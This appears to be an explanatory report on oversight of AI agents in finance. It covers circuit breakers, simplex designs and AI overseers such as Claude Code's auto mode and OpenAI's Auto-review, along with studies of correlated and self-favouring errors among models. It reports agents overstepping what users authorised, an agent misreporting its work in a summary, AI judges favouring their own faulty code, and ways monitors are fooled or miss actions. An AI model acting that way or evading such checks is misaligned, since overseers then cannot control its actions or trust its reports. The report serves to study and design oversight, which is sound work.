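One firm's breaker cannot stop a problem caused by many firms acting together. Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (30 June 2026) that AI agents that respond similarly to the same events could amplify swings in a market already under stress. The risk is greater if many firms rely on the same few AI suppliers.

Breeden said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly. The Bank is helping to build simulations of how agents might behave. Breeden suggested using them to explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Members of Parliament had already criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in January for a "wait-and-see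 approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

The simulations are part of Project Logos, which the Bank of England runs with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. Language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers compare their choices with those of simple rule-based managers. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results. The BIS plans to study what makes agents act alike, whether this makes stress worse, and which interventions change their behaviour.

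*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes an earlier simulation in which language models with different strategies traded in an artificial stock market. The models followed their strategies consistently. This offers a little evidence that firms could make a market more varied by giving their agents different instructions, and that agents with similar instructions would keep selling together as prices fell, when some human traders might reconsider.

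The AI Consortium, a group of outside experts that advises the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, has doubted whether existing stops suit the shorter decision times that AI brings. A breaker that takes 15 seconds to confirm a problem gives fast agents time to make many decisions. Longer pauses may not solve this. The 2010 pause worked because it brought back buyers who disagreed with the price. If every agent reaches the same conclusion during a five-minute pause, they will all sell again when trading resumes. The pause then has to be long enough for people to step in.

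A market-wide stop also has to cover everything traders can switch to. In 2010 futures paused while shares went on falling, and in 2015 the exchanges followed different procedures. A stop that applied only to AI agents could be hard to enforce, because an exchange may have no way to tell whether an agent, an older program or a person decided on an order.

Critics of circuit breakers argue that traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, and so push the price to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In China, for example, a breaker introduced on 4 January 2016 paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. It closed the market on its first day. On 7 January it did so again after less than 15 minutes of actual trading, and the fall from 5% to 7% took only a minute or two. China's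 securities regulator suspended the breaker that evening and acknowledged that it had a magnet effect.

American experience suggests the opposite. The US market-wide breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, each time at its first threshold of 7%. The index did not reach the second threshold, 13%, on any of those days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of exchanges and their industry advisers, who had helped to design the breaker, so it was not neutral.

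The difference may lie partly in the thresholds. In China, traders still holding shares after the first halt knew that if the market fell another two percentage points, they couldn't sell until the next day. In America the next threshold was six points away, and reaching it would bring only another 15-minute pause. The two markets also differed in many other ways, and shares in China might have fallen as far without a breaker. But if regulators build a market-wide stop for AI agents, they should probably leave a wide gap between the first pause and a full closure, since agents can work out how close a threshold is and sell within a fraction of a second.

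## Deciding which checks an AI may perform

The invented bank would still pay the £4,000 invoice for repairs that never happened. The payment breaks none of the gateway's rules, and a single ordinary payment to a known supplier would not trigger the monitor or the circuit breakers. To catch it, someone or something has to read the invoice, the emails and the maintenance records and notice that nobody did the work. If people did this at three minutes per payment, it would take 14,400 hours a day, or 1,800 full-time reviewers.

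An AI overseer could do the reading, but engineers, regulators and critics disagree about whether it should and how much power it should have over the payments.

### The case for AI overseers

The work requires judging meaning in volumes that only software can handle. People can write rules only against failures they foresee, and *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent built on a language model may fail. An AI overseer can apply a general instruction, such as "pay only for work that the supplier has done", to a trick its designers never thought of. It can also judge intent. If a manager writes "can we settle this one early?", a rule can detect the word "settle", but an overseer can tell that the manager was asking a question, not ordering a payment.

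Financial regulators have started to take AI monitoring seriously. The Financial Stability Board's June draft allows for monitoring "performed by AI". A May 2026 supervisory toolkit, which Regulation Tomorrow describes as non-binding, includes the securities regulators' experiments with "AI as a judge", reported by The Asian Banker. A stated need and a few trials don't show that such monitoring works. The FSB's final guidance in October was also more cautious. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that they "do not reason like humans", which also applies to an overseer built on a similar model.

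Emre Kazim, whose company Holistic AI sells software for governing AI, sets conditions for letting one AI oversee another in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026). The overseer must be independent of the system it watches, people must set the rules and thresholds, and every action must be logged and reversible. Under these conditions, the case for AI oversight is strong for the bank's invoice filing and weaker for its payments, which the bank can only sometimes reverse.

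### The case for rules alone

An engineer can verify a rule such as the £10,000 limit with a few tests on either side of the boundary, but can't test an AI overseer as thoroughly because the invoices it might have to read can vary without limit.

A rule also gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) points out that language models often don't, even when they answer correctly. If the overseer passes an invoice on Monday and blocks an identical one on Tuesday, the bank has no reason to give the supplier, and an auditor may be unable to reproduce either decision. The same paper describes two agents that share a $100,000 budget and act independently. Each can make a purchase that looks affordable, but together they overspend. An AI judge that assesses one purchase at a time could approve both, while a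 running total like the gateway's would stop the second.

Persuasion also doesn't work on a rule. A forged invoice might include the line "the finance director has already approved this payment", which may sway a language model but has no effect on a comparison of two numbers.

Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked on payment and messaging systems, argues for this approach in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM. Despite the title, he wants people to write the rules and software to enforce them at machine speed, as he explains in a reply to a reader. Routine work such as transaction monitoring would run this way, and anything complicated would go to a person. The reader had objected that legal and ethical standards depend on context and are often disputed, so turning them into code conceals a judgement. The bank's repair invoice is an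 example. Software couldn't check "pay what we owe", so the rule became "pay what matches an invoice", and the dishonest supplier profits because a payment can match an invoice without being owed.

### The simplex design

Safety engineers have long had a way to use a component they cannot verify. In the simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha, a complex controller runs the system while things go well and a simple, verified one takes over before they go wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts:

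- **The primary controller** does the job well but nobody has fully verified it. It may be a neural network, a large program or a human pilot.
- **The safety controller** does much less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- **The monitor** watches for an approaching breach of a safety limit.
- **The decision logic** chooses which controller's commands take effect.

On an aircraft, the primary controller might fly the most efficient route, while the safety controller can only climb and turn away from the ground. Control has to switch to the safety controller while there is still room to climb, so the monitor must predict where the aircraft could be a moment later. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safety controller need not match the primary controller's abilities. It only has to be simple enough to verify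 and able to keep the system safe or return it to safety.

At the invented bank, the payment agents and their AI overseer would together be the primary controller. The safety controller would be a short program that pays regular bills to accounts the bank has paid before and holds all other payments. The gateway would total the payments that match no invoice and switch between the two controllers. If the payment system always contains 12 seconds' worth of payments that nobody can recall, up to £20,000 may still go out after the switch. If the managers tolerate a loss of £50,000, the gateway therefore has to switch when the total reaches £30,000.

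The bank can delay most payments, which gives it one advantage over the aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. But the design limits only the harm that the monitor can measure. Height and speed are easy to measure, but the monitor does not count the false repair bill because it matches an invoice. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) presents it as an open question how to adapt such methods to language-model agents, which fail through errors of reasoning rather than broken hardware or faulty logic.

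A later version relaxes the need for a verified backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace verification in advance. In one of their case studies, the neural networks that kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks blocked those commands. An unreliable component can therefore be useful if a simple test can judge each of its proposals. This suits an AI that proposes payment limits, which software can compare with fixed bounds, but not one that decides whether an invoice is genuine, since no simple test exists for that.

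### The case for neither

Some critics think firms should not run agents they cannot supervise, whatever checks surround them. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an article by a member of Futurium, a European Commission online forum, describes how automated oversight could make matters worse. In its scenario, firms release unstable systems that act too fast for people to check. When the checks fail, the firms blame a lack of oversight rather than the systems. They then buy automated oversight built on the same kinds of model, which may share the systems' weaknesses, and present it as proof of care to justify releasing more systems. The article compares this with credit ratings before 2008, when rated companies paid for the ratings and regulators relied on them. AI developers can likewise profit from both the agents and the tools that monitor them.

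The article proposes making the models themselves reliable first. But it gives no way to tell when a model is reliable enough, and firms have always used controls to manage fallible components, including people. It also treats one law firm's court filing with invented citations as proof that human review cannot work, though one case is far too little evidence for that conclusion.

Its account of the incentives is more persuasive, and it raises the question of whether the bank's managers would run these agents without the overseer. If they would, the overseer reduces a risk they already accept. If they wouldn't, every fraud it misses is a loss they incurred because they relied on it, and they need a good estimate of its miss rate before they agree to run the agents.

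### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped reading them closely. Auto mode gives the decision to a classifier, which at first ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works in four steps:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that change nothing, such as reading files. They also let through edits inside the user's project, which the user can inspect and reverse later.
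2. Every other action goes to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same material and may clear it.
4. If the second stage blocks it too, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

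The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also removes the files and web pages that the agent has read, which might contain instructions hidden by an attacker. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

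Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. "Overeager" actions are ones where the agent went beyond what its user had authorised.

| What Anthropic measured | Actions tested | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

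The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and roughly tripled the misses. The false-alarm rate is fairly precise because the sample is large. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a set of code changes, which did not authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

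In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans and published further results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

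This is good evidence that people who click through prompts are poor overseers. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. But most users had not been reviewing carefully before either, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. The rollout also fits the critics' prediction, because Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to let agents work alone for longer and announced in October that it would become the default in most Claude apps.

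Outside testers found more gaps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic's changes in response cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. A separate test, described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, used 128 scenarios where it was unclear what the user had permitted. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier.

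Published miss rates for auto mode range from under 6% to 81%, mostly because the tests contained different things. A bank therefore has to test an overseer on false invoices to find out how many it would miss.

Anthropic has since added "hard denies", types of action that the classifier may not approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. A model still has to recognise that an action would leak a secret, so these are not hard limits of the kind that ordinary software checks. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

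### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a fixed boundary. It works inside a sandbox, where ordinary software restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Only requests to go outside the sandbox reach the AI reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

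The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% if the users were right. It caught 90.3% of invented overeager actions. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it receives the agent's messages and tool results and can look things up. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but it also reads text that may mislead it, and OpenAI's testers found ways to trick it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues write that the approach "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and do not expect firm guarantees from it.

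OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer cannot enlarge the sandbox or switch on network access for later actions. If a user overrides a refusal, the override covers one more attempt at exactly the same action, and the reviewer may refuse again.

### Four grants of authority

How much an overseer's mistakes matter depends on whether the firm lets it advise a person, block actions, approve actions that would otherwise wait for a person, or change the limits. The table gives the cost of one error of each kind at the invented bank, using illustrative figures.

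| The overseer may | One error | Cost | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | It warns a reviewer about a genuine payment | £1.50 of the reviewer's time | Yes, the reviewer ignores the warning |
| Block | It holds a genuine payment | About £5 in late fees, sometimes far more | Mostly, by releasing the payment |
| Approve | It releases a large fraudulent payment | £5,000 | Sometimes |
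| Change the limits | It raises a cap during a fault | £3 million in half an hour | The cap, yes; the payments, only sometimes |

**Advising.** In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a speaker from OpenAI says that a model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. The speaker once spent an hour on a comment that looked wrong before finding that the model was right, so taking advice seriously can require much more than three minutes. Advice also helps only with actions that people look at. At the bank, those are the 2,880 payments a day that go to reviewers, which don't include the false repair bill.

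An overseer that can block payments can also read all the others. With Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate, it would hold about 1,150 genuine payments a day. Each would cost the bank £5 plus three minutes of a reviewer's time, for a total of about £7,500 a day. If 30 payments a day are fraudulent, at £500 each, and the overseer catches 83% of them, it saves about £12,500 a day. Twice as many false alarms would cost about £15,000 a day, more than the overseer saves.

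An overseer that can only block cannot release anything that the gateway or a reviewer has refused. If it misses a fraud, the bank is no worse off than it would be without the overseer, as long as nobody has removed another control in reliance on it. Its worst failure is to block everything. The gateway can guard against that by counting the overseer's blocks and calling a person if there are more than 40 in ten minutes, compared with the usual eight or so.

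Letting agents try again after a block, as both coding products do, resolves many false alarms without involving a person, but it also gives a bad payment more chances to get through. If the overseer misses 10% of bad payments on each attempt and the attempts are independent, 27% get through within three attempts.

**Approving.** Here the overseer replaces the reviewers of the 2,880 payments, who cost £720 a day. Say 30 of these payments are fraudulent, at an average of £5,000. Each percentage point added to the miss rate then costs £1,500 a day, more than twice the reviewers' wages. The bank should therefore use whichever misses less fraud, which it can measure by planting false invoices among the payments each one checks. Auto mode also belongs in this category because it lets through actions that used to wait for the user, although Anthropic describes it mainly by what it blocks.

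Meta uses a system called RADAR to approve many changes to its code automatically. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. The changes it put into use caused problems in live systems at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. But RADAR takes account of how risky each change is, so people probably reviewed the harder ones, and the comparison doesn't show that RADAR reviews better than they do.

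A firm can also divide an approval between the AI and a rule. The AI estimates the probability p that an action is harmful, and ordinary software approves it only if:

p < cost of a wrong refusal ÷ (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of a wrong approval)

If a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 9%. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study that applied both weightings to code changes. With equal weights, the system accepted between 58% and 68% of the changes. At ten to one, every version of the system rejected all of them, because the AI could not separate good changes from bad ones well enough to justify accepting any.

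The bank's threshold would be stricter still. A 30-second review of a payment costs 25p, and approving a fraudulent one costs £5,000. If the reviewer would catch the fraud, the overseer should approve only payments with less than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being fraudulent. To confirm that the overseer's scores were that accurate, the bank would need about 60,000 such payments with no fraud among them.

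**Changing the limits.** One wrong change to a limit affects every later action. For example, when a fault makes the agents pay every invoice twice, the bank's cap of £150,000 in any 60 seconds stops the payments after a loss of £50,000. But if the overseer mistakes the doubled payments for a month-end rush and raises the cap to £300,000, the payments, at £200,000 a minute, never reach it. The bank then loses £100,000 a minute until somebody notices.

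The AI can still do most of the work of setting limits if a person approves the result, as at the bank where an agent drafts fraud rules for the fraud team to approve. This is efficient because a person reviews each rule once, and the rule then applies to millions of payments. The FSB doesn't report how many drafts the team rejects, which would help show how closely the team reads them.

### Tightening limits but never loosening them

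When a fault is already doing harm, waiting for a person lets the harm continue. One compromise is to let the overseer tighten a limit immediately but allow only people to loosen it. RiskGate and Santander's scheme both restrict their software this way. Under this rule, the overseer could not have raised the bank's cap to £300,000, but it could have lowered it to £120,000, which would have stopped the doubled payments after 12 seconds and £20,000.

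The bank's busiest minutes reach £140,000 even when nothing is wrong. If the overseer lowers the cap to £120,000 on a false alarm, payments will exceed it in the next busy minute and all of them will stop. Most suppliers can wait an hour, but if a held invoice leaves a small firm unable to pay its staff on Friday, paying the firm on Monday doesn't undo the harm. A fraudster could also send forged invoices in a competitor's name until the overseer cut off the competitor's payments.

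Smaller errors add up, as RiskGate's false alarms would. Suppose that each day the overseer wrongly cuts the payment cap of one agent in 100 from £10,000 to £500, and that nobody restores it. After 30 days, about 26 of the bank's 100 agents are working under the lower cap. If a fifth of payments are above £500, about 15,000 payments a day go to people, and checking them takes 125 hours of work a day even at 30 seconds each. Staff under that pressure may well restore every cap at once, including those the overseer had good reason to cut.

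Some limits also have no safe direction to move in. The bank might limit how many suspicious accounts an agent can freeze in an hour. Lowering that number protects honest customers from a faulty agent but gives fraudsters more time to empty the accounts that stay open. The one-way rule doesn't help with such limits, so people should set them themselves.

The rule is a sensible default for caps on money going out if each cut is temporary and cannot go below a set minimum. The bank could forbid the overseer to lower the 60-second cap below £145,000, which leaves room for a normal busy minute. Cuts to an agent's payment cap could expire after four hours, when the gateway would restore the figure people had set. One false alarm would then send reviewers about 96 payments, or 48 minutes' work. An attacker might wait for the four hours to pass, or a real fault might last longer. If the overseer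 cuts the same cap again soon after the first cut expires, the gateway should therefore keep the lower figure and call someone with authority to raise it.

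## Testing whether the AI overseer makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks

To estimate how many bad payments will get through, the invented bank needs to know the overseer's miss rate and whether the overseer misses the same forgeries that fool the payment agent. The second check adds nothing when a forgery fools both.

### The chance that both fail

Suppose fraudsters send the bank 1,000 forged invoices. The payment agent accepts 10% of them, and the overseer would also pass 10% if it judged all 1,000. If their errors are independent, the overseer passes ten of the 100 that fooled the agent, so 1% of the forgeries get through. The general formula is:

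chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both systems always fail on the same cases. If each system fails 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, the chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%.

| 1,000 forged invoices, correlation 0.3 | Overseer would catch | Overseer would miss |
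|---|---|---|
| Agent rejects | 837 | 63 |
| Agent accepts | 63 | 37 |

The overseer misses 10% of all forgeries but 37% of those that fooled the agent, which are the only ones that can cost the bank money. If 300 forged invoices arrive each day and each one that gets past both costs £500, the bank loses about £5,600 a day. It would lose £1,500 a day if the overseer's errors were independent of the agent's.

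The same correlation can correspond to very different amounts of overlap. If the overseer misses only 1% of forgeries and the agent still accepts 10%, a correlation of 0.3 means that nearly all the overseer's misses are also the agent's. About ten forgeries in 1,000 then get past both, compared with one if the errors were independent and 37 if the overseer also missed 10%. A more accurate overseer is therefore worth having even if it shares almost all its errors with the agent.

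### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the computer takes the majority answer. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do so.

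Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

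Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent errors would have produced about 127 such tests. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the students had made the same mistake without any contact with each other. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes on the same parts.

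The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating the work. The original paper concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that they are useless.

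Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many versions contained the same geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

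Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per version to 131 per group, when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three versions. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very poor version, which had failed 10,469 tests. The worst groups failed 419 tests, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three versions make.

### How similar are language models' errors?

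*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

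This measure shows how often a firm comparing two models' answers would see no disagreement even though both were wrong. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the correlation in the formula.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

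Two checks that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases by chance. The bank's agent and overseer in the table above agree on 87.4%, which is 30% of the way from chance to full agreement, so their similarity is 0.3, the same as their correlation. The full measure also accounts for whether two wrong answers are the same and how confident each model was.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions, without giving them an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67%. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models,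 the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

Newer models still share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation averaged 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. These were exam questions with known answers, so the figures for judging invoices could be higher or lower. If these figures held at the bank, between 4% and 5% of forgeries would get past both checks, four to five times as many as if the errors were independent.

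*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests oversight more directly. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed code that the same ten models had written. Each reviewer judged 1,090 faulty pieces of code and 1,090 correct ones. The models that wrote the faulty code had submitted it as finished, so the reviewers faced only mistakes that had already got past one model.

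The ten reviewers did little better than guessing. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code. The other three, all from OpenAI, accepted less of it but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, rejected the faulty version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of pairs. Claude Code's auto mode did much better, blocking 89% of planted dangerous commands, but a dangerous command is probably easier to recognise than code that leaves out one requirement.

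### Do models favour their own work?

In the same experiment, OpenAI's three models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty code but 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected less of their own correct code, so they seem more lenient towards their own work in general. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own faulty code and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference.

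Leniency can also depend on how a firm asks the question. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. When a model rated code in a new conversation, it had a 99% chance of scoring a random piece of working code above a random piece of broken code. That chance fell to 89% when the model rated code it had just written in the same reply. In one test, models were five times more likely to approve insecure code if it appeared as their own earlier work.

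Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias came mostly from leaving the action in the model's own part of the conversation. The bank can therefore easily avoid much of this bias by starting a new conversation for each review.

An AI judge can favour answers from other models in its family as well as its own. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The order of the answers mattered more, and swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons. These models date from around 2024. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong sign that newer judges favoured their own families. A firm shouldn't assume that its overseer has this bias, but it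 can easily test for it.

### Where shared errors come from

Overlapping training data is one likely source of shared mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that AI companies train on much of the same public text and sometimes adapt the same underlying models, so coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models err independently. In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A bank that used one to check the other would have wrongly thought it was getting two independent judgements.

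Using one supplier for both the agent and its overseer adds further risks. The supplier may update both models on the same day and introduce the same weakness, or an outage may disable both at once. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report lists concentration, supply-chain risks and business continuity among the things financial firms should manage when they use other companies' AI. If many banks use the same few suppliers, a forgery that gets past one bank's agent and overseer may work at all of them, much as similar trading agents may all sell at once.

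A misleading document, such as an invoice with a forged note of approval, can also fool two unrelated models at once. The bank's own instructions can have the same effect. If the bank tells both models to "pay what matches an invoice", both will follow that instruction and approve the false repair bill.

Worse, the overseer may read only the agent's account of what it did. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of how people check web agents, describes an agent that reported in its summary that it had found a product meeting every requirement, when it had failed to apply the right search filters. Nothing in the summary reveals the error. If the bank's agent writes "I confirmed the repair with the site manager", the overseer needs the call record or the manager's reply, since the sentence could be wrong.

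### A different model

Buying the overseer from another company seems to reduce shared mistakes only slightly. In Chen's mixed set of questions, the average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.53 if they came from the same family and 0.46 if they came from different families. At those correlations, if the agent and the overseer each miss 10% of forgeries, changing families would cut the share that gets past both from about 5.8% to 5.1%. On the harder questions, the two correlations were almost the same.

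The gain is small, and the bank can lose it by choosing a weaker model. With these correlations, an overseer from another family lets through fewer forgeries than the one it replaces only if its own miss rate is below about 12%, compared with 10% for the old overseer.

Other studies found more benefit from using different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When one model wrote all five programs, the figure was below 30%. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a second model audited one set of tasks and found three faults that the first model had missed in its own work, though one example is weak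 evidence.

Adding more models soon stops helping. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 91%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but on some of them the others outvoted it. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so a firm can't use pairs alone to work out how often a large group will fail together.

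The bank could instead hold a payment if any one of its overseers objects. This would stop bad payments that only one overseer recognizes, which a vote would let through, but it would also produce more false alarms. Five overseers with auto mode's false-alarm rate could hold up to 5,700 genuine payments a day instead of 1,150, though fewer if they tend to raise the same false alarms.

### Different evidence

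Giving the overseer different information seems more promising. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested monitors on 295 failures by programs that agents had written to play the video game Seaquest. A signal based on whether the program was succeeding missed 35% of the failures, and one based on statistics about its behaviour missed 6%. The full monitor, which used both, missed 3%. If the two signals had missed failures independently, it would have missed 2.1%, so they were close to independent. Game data is much cleaner than a bank's records, however, so the bank would probably benefit less.

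To check the repair bill, the bank could have the overseer read the building's entry log and the maintenance team's records. The supplier can forge an invoice and a job sheet, but probably can't alter a log showing that none of its workers entered the building that week. The agent also should not be able to edit these records or choose which ones the overseer reads.

An overseer with access to more documents takes longer, handles more private data and reads more text that might mislead it. The bank could limit the extra checks to payments where they are most likely to matter, such as bills for services that leave nothing behind to inspect.

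### A rule as a backstop

A rule can catch forgeries that both models miss, much as the simplex design falls back on a simple controller. With a correlation of 0.3, about 11 of the 300 daily forgeries get past both the agent and the overseer. If four fifths of forgeries request payment to an unlisted account, and those are as convincing as the rest, the gateway's list of approved accounts stops about nine of the 11. But the rule would not stop payments to the dishonest repair firm, because its account is on the list.

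Some evidence from coding supports checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. On their own, the agents completed 51% of the chains. When an outside test reported only that a request had failed, and the agents had one chance to fix it, they completed 59%. The agents' own tests barely reduced their mistakes, probably because an agent that misunderstands a request writes tests with the same misunderstanding.

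Their outside test was nearly ideal because it used the same hidden tests that determined the final score. Payments have no such test, and the closest equivalent may be a short form filled in by the manager who orders a repair. The manager would record the price on the form and later confirm that the work was done. The gateway could then refuse any repair bill without a matching form, so the bank would no longer rely on a model to decide whether the work was done.

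### Planting forgeries to measure the overlap

None of these studies can tell the bank how often its own overseer fails. To find out, it can plant forged invoices, as it would to test its monitor. To measure a miss rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, it needs about this many:

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

| Miss rate | Margin | Planted forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 10 points either way | 90 |
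| 10% | 4 points | 220 |
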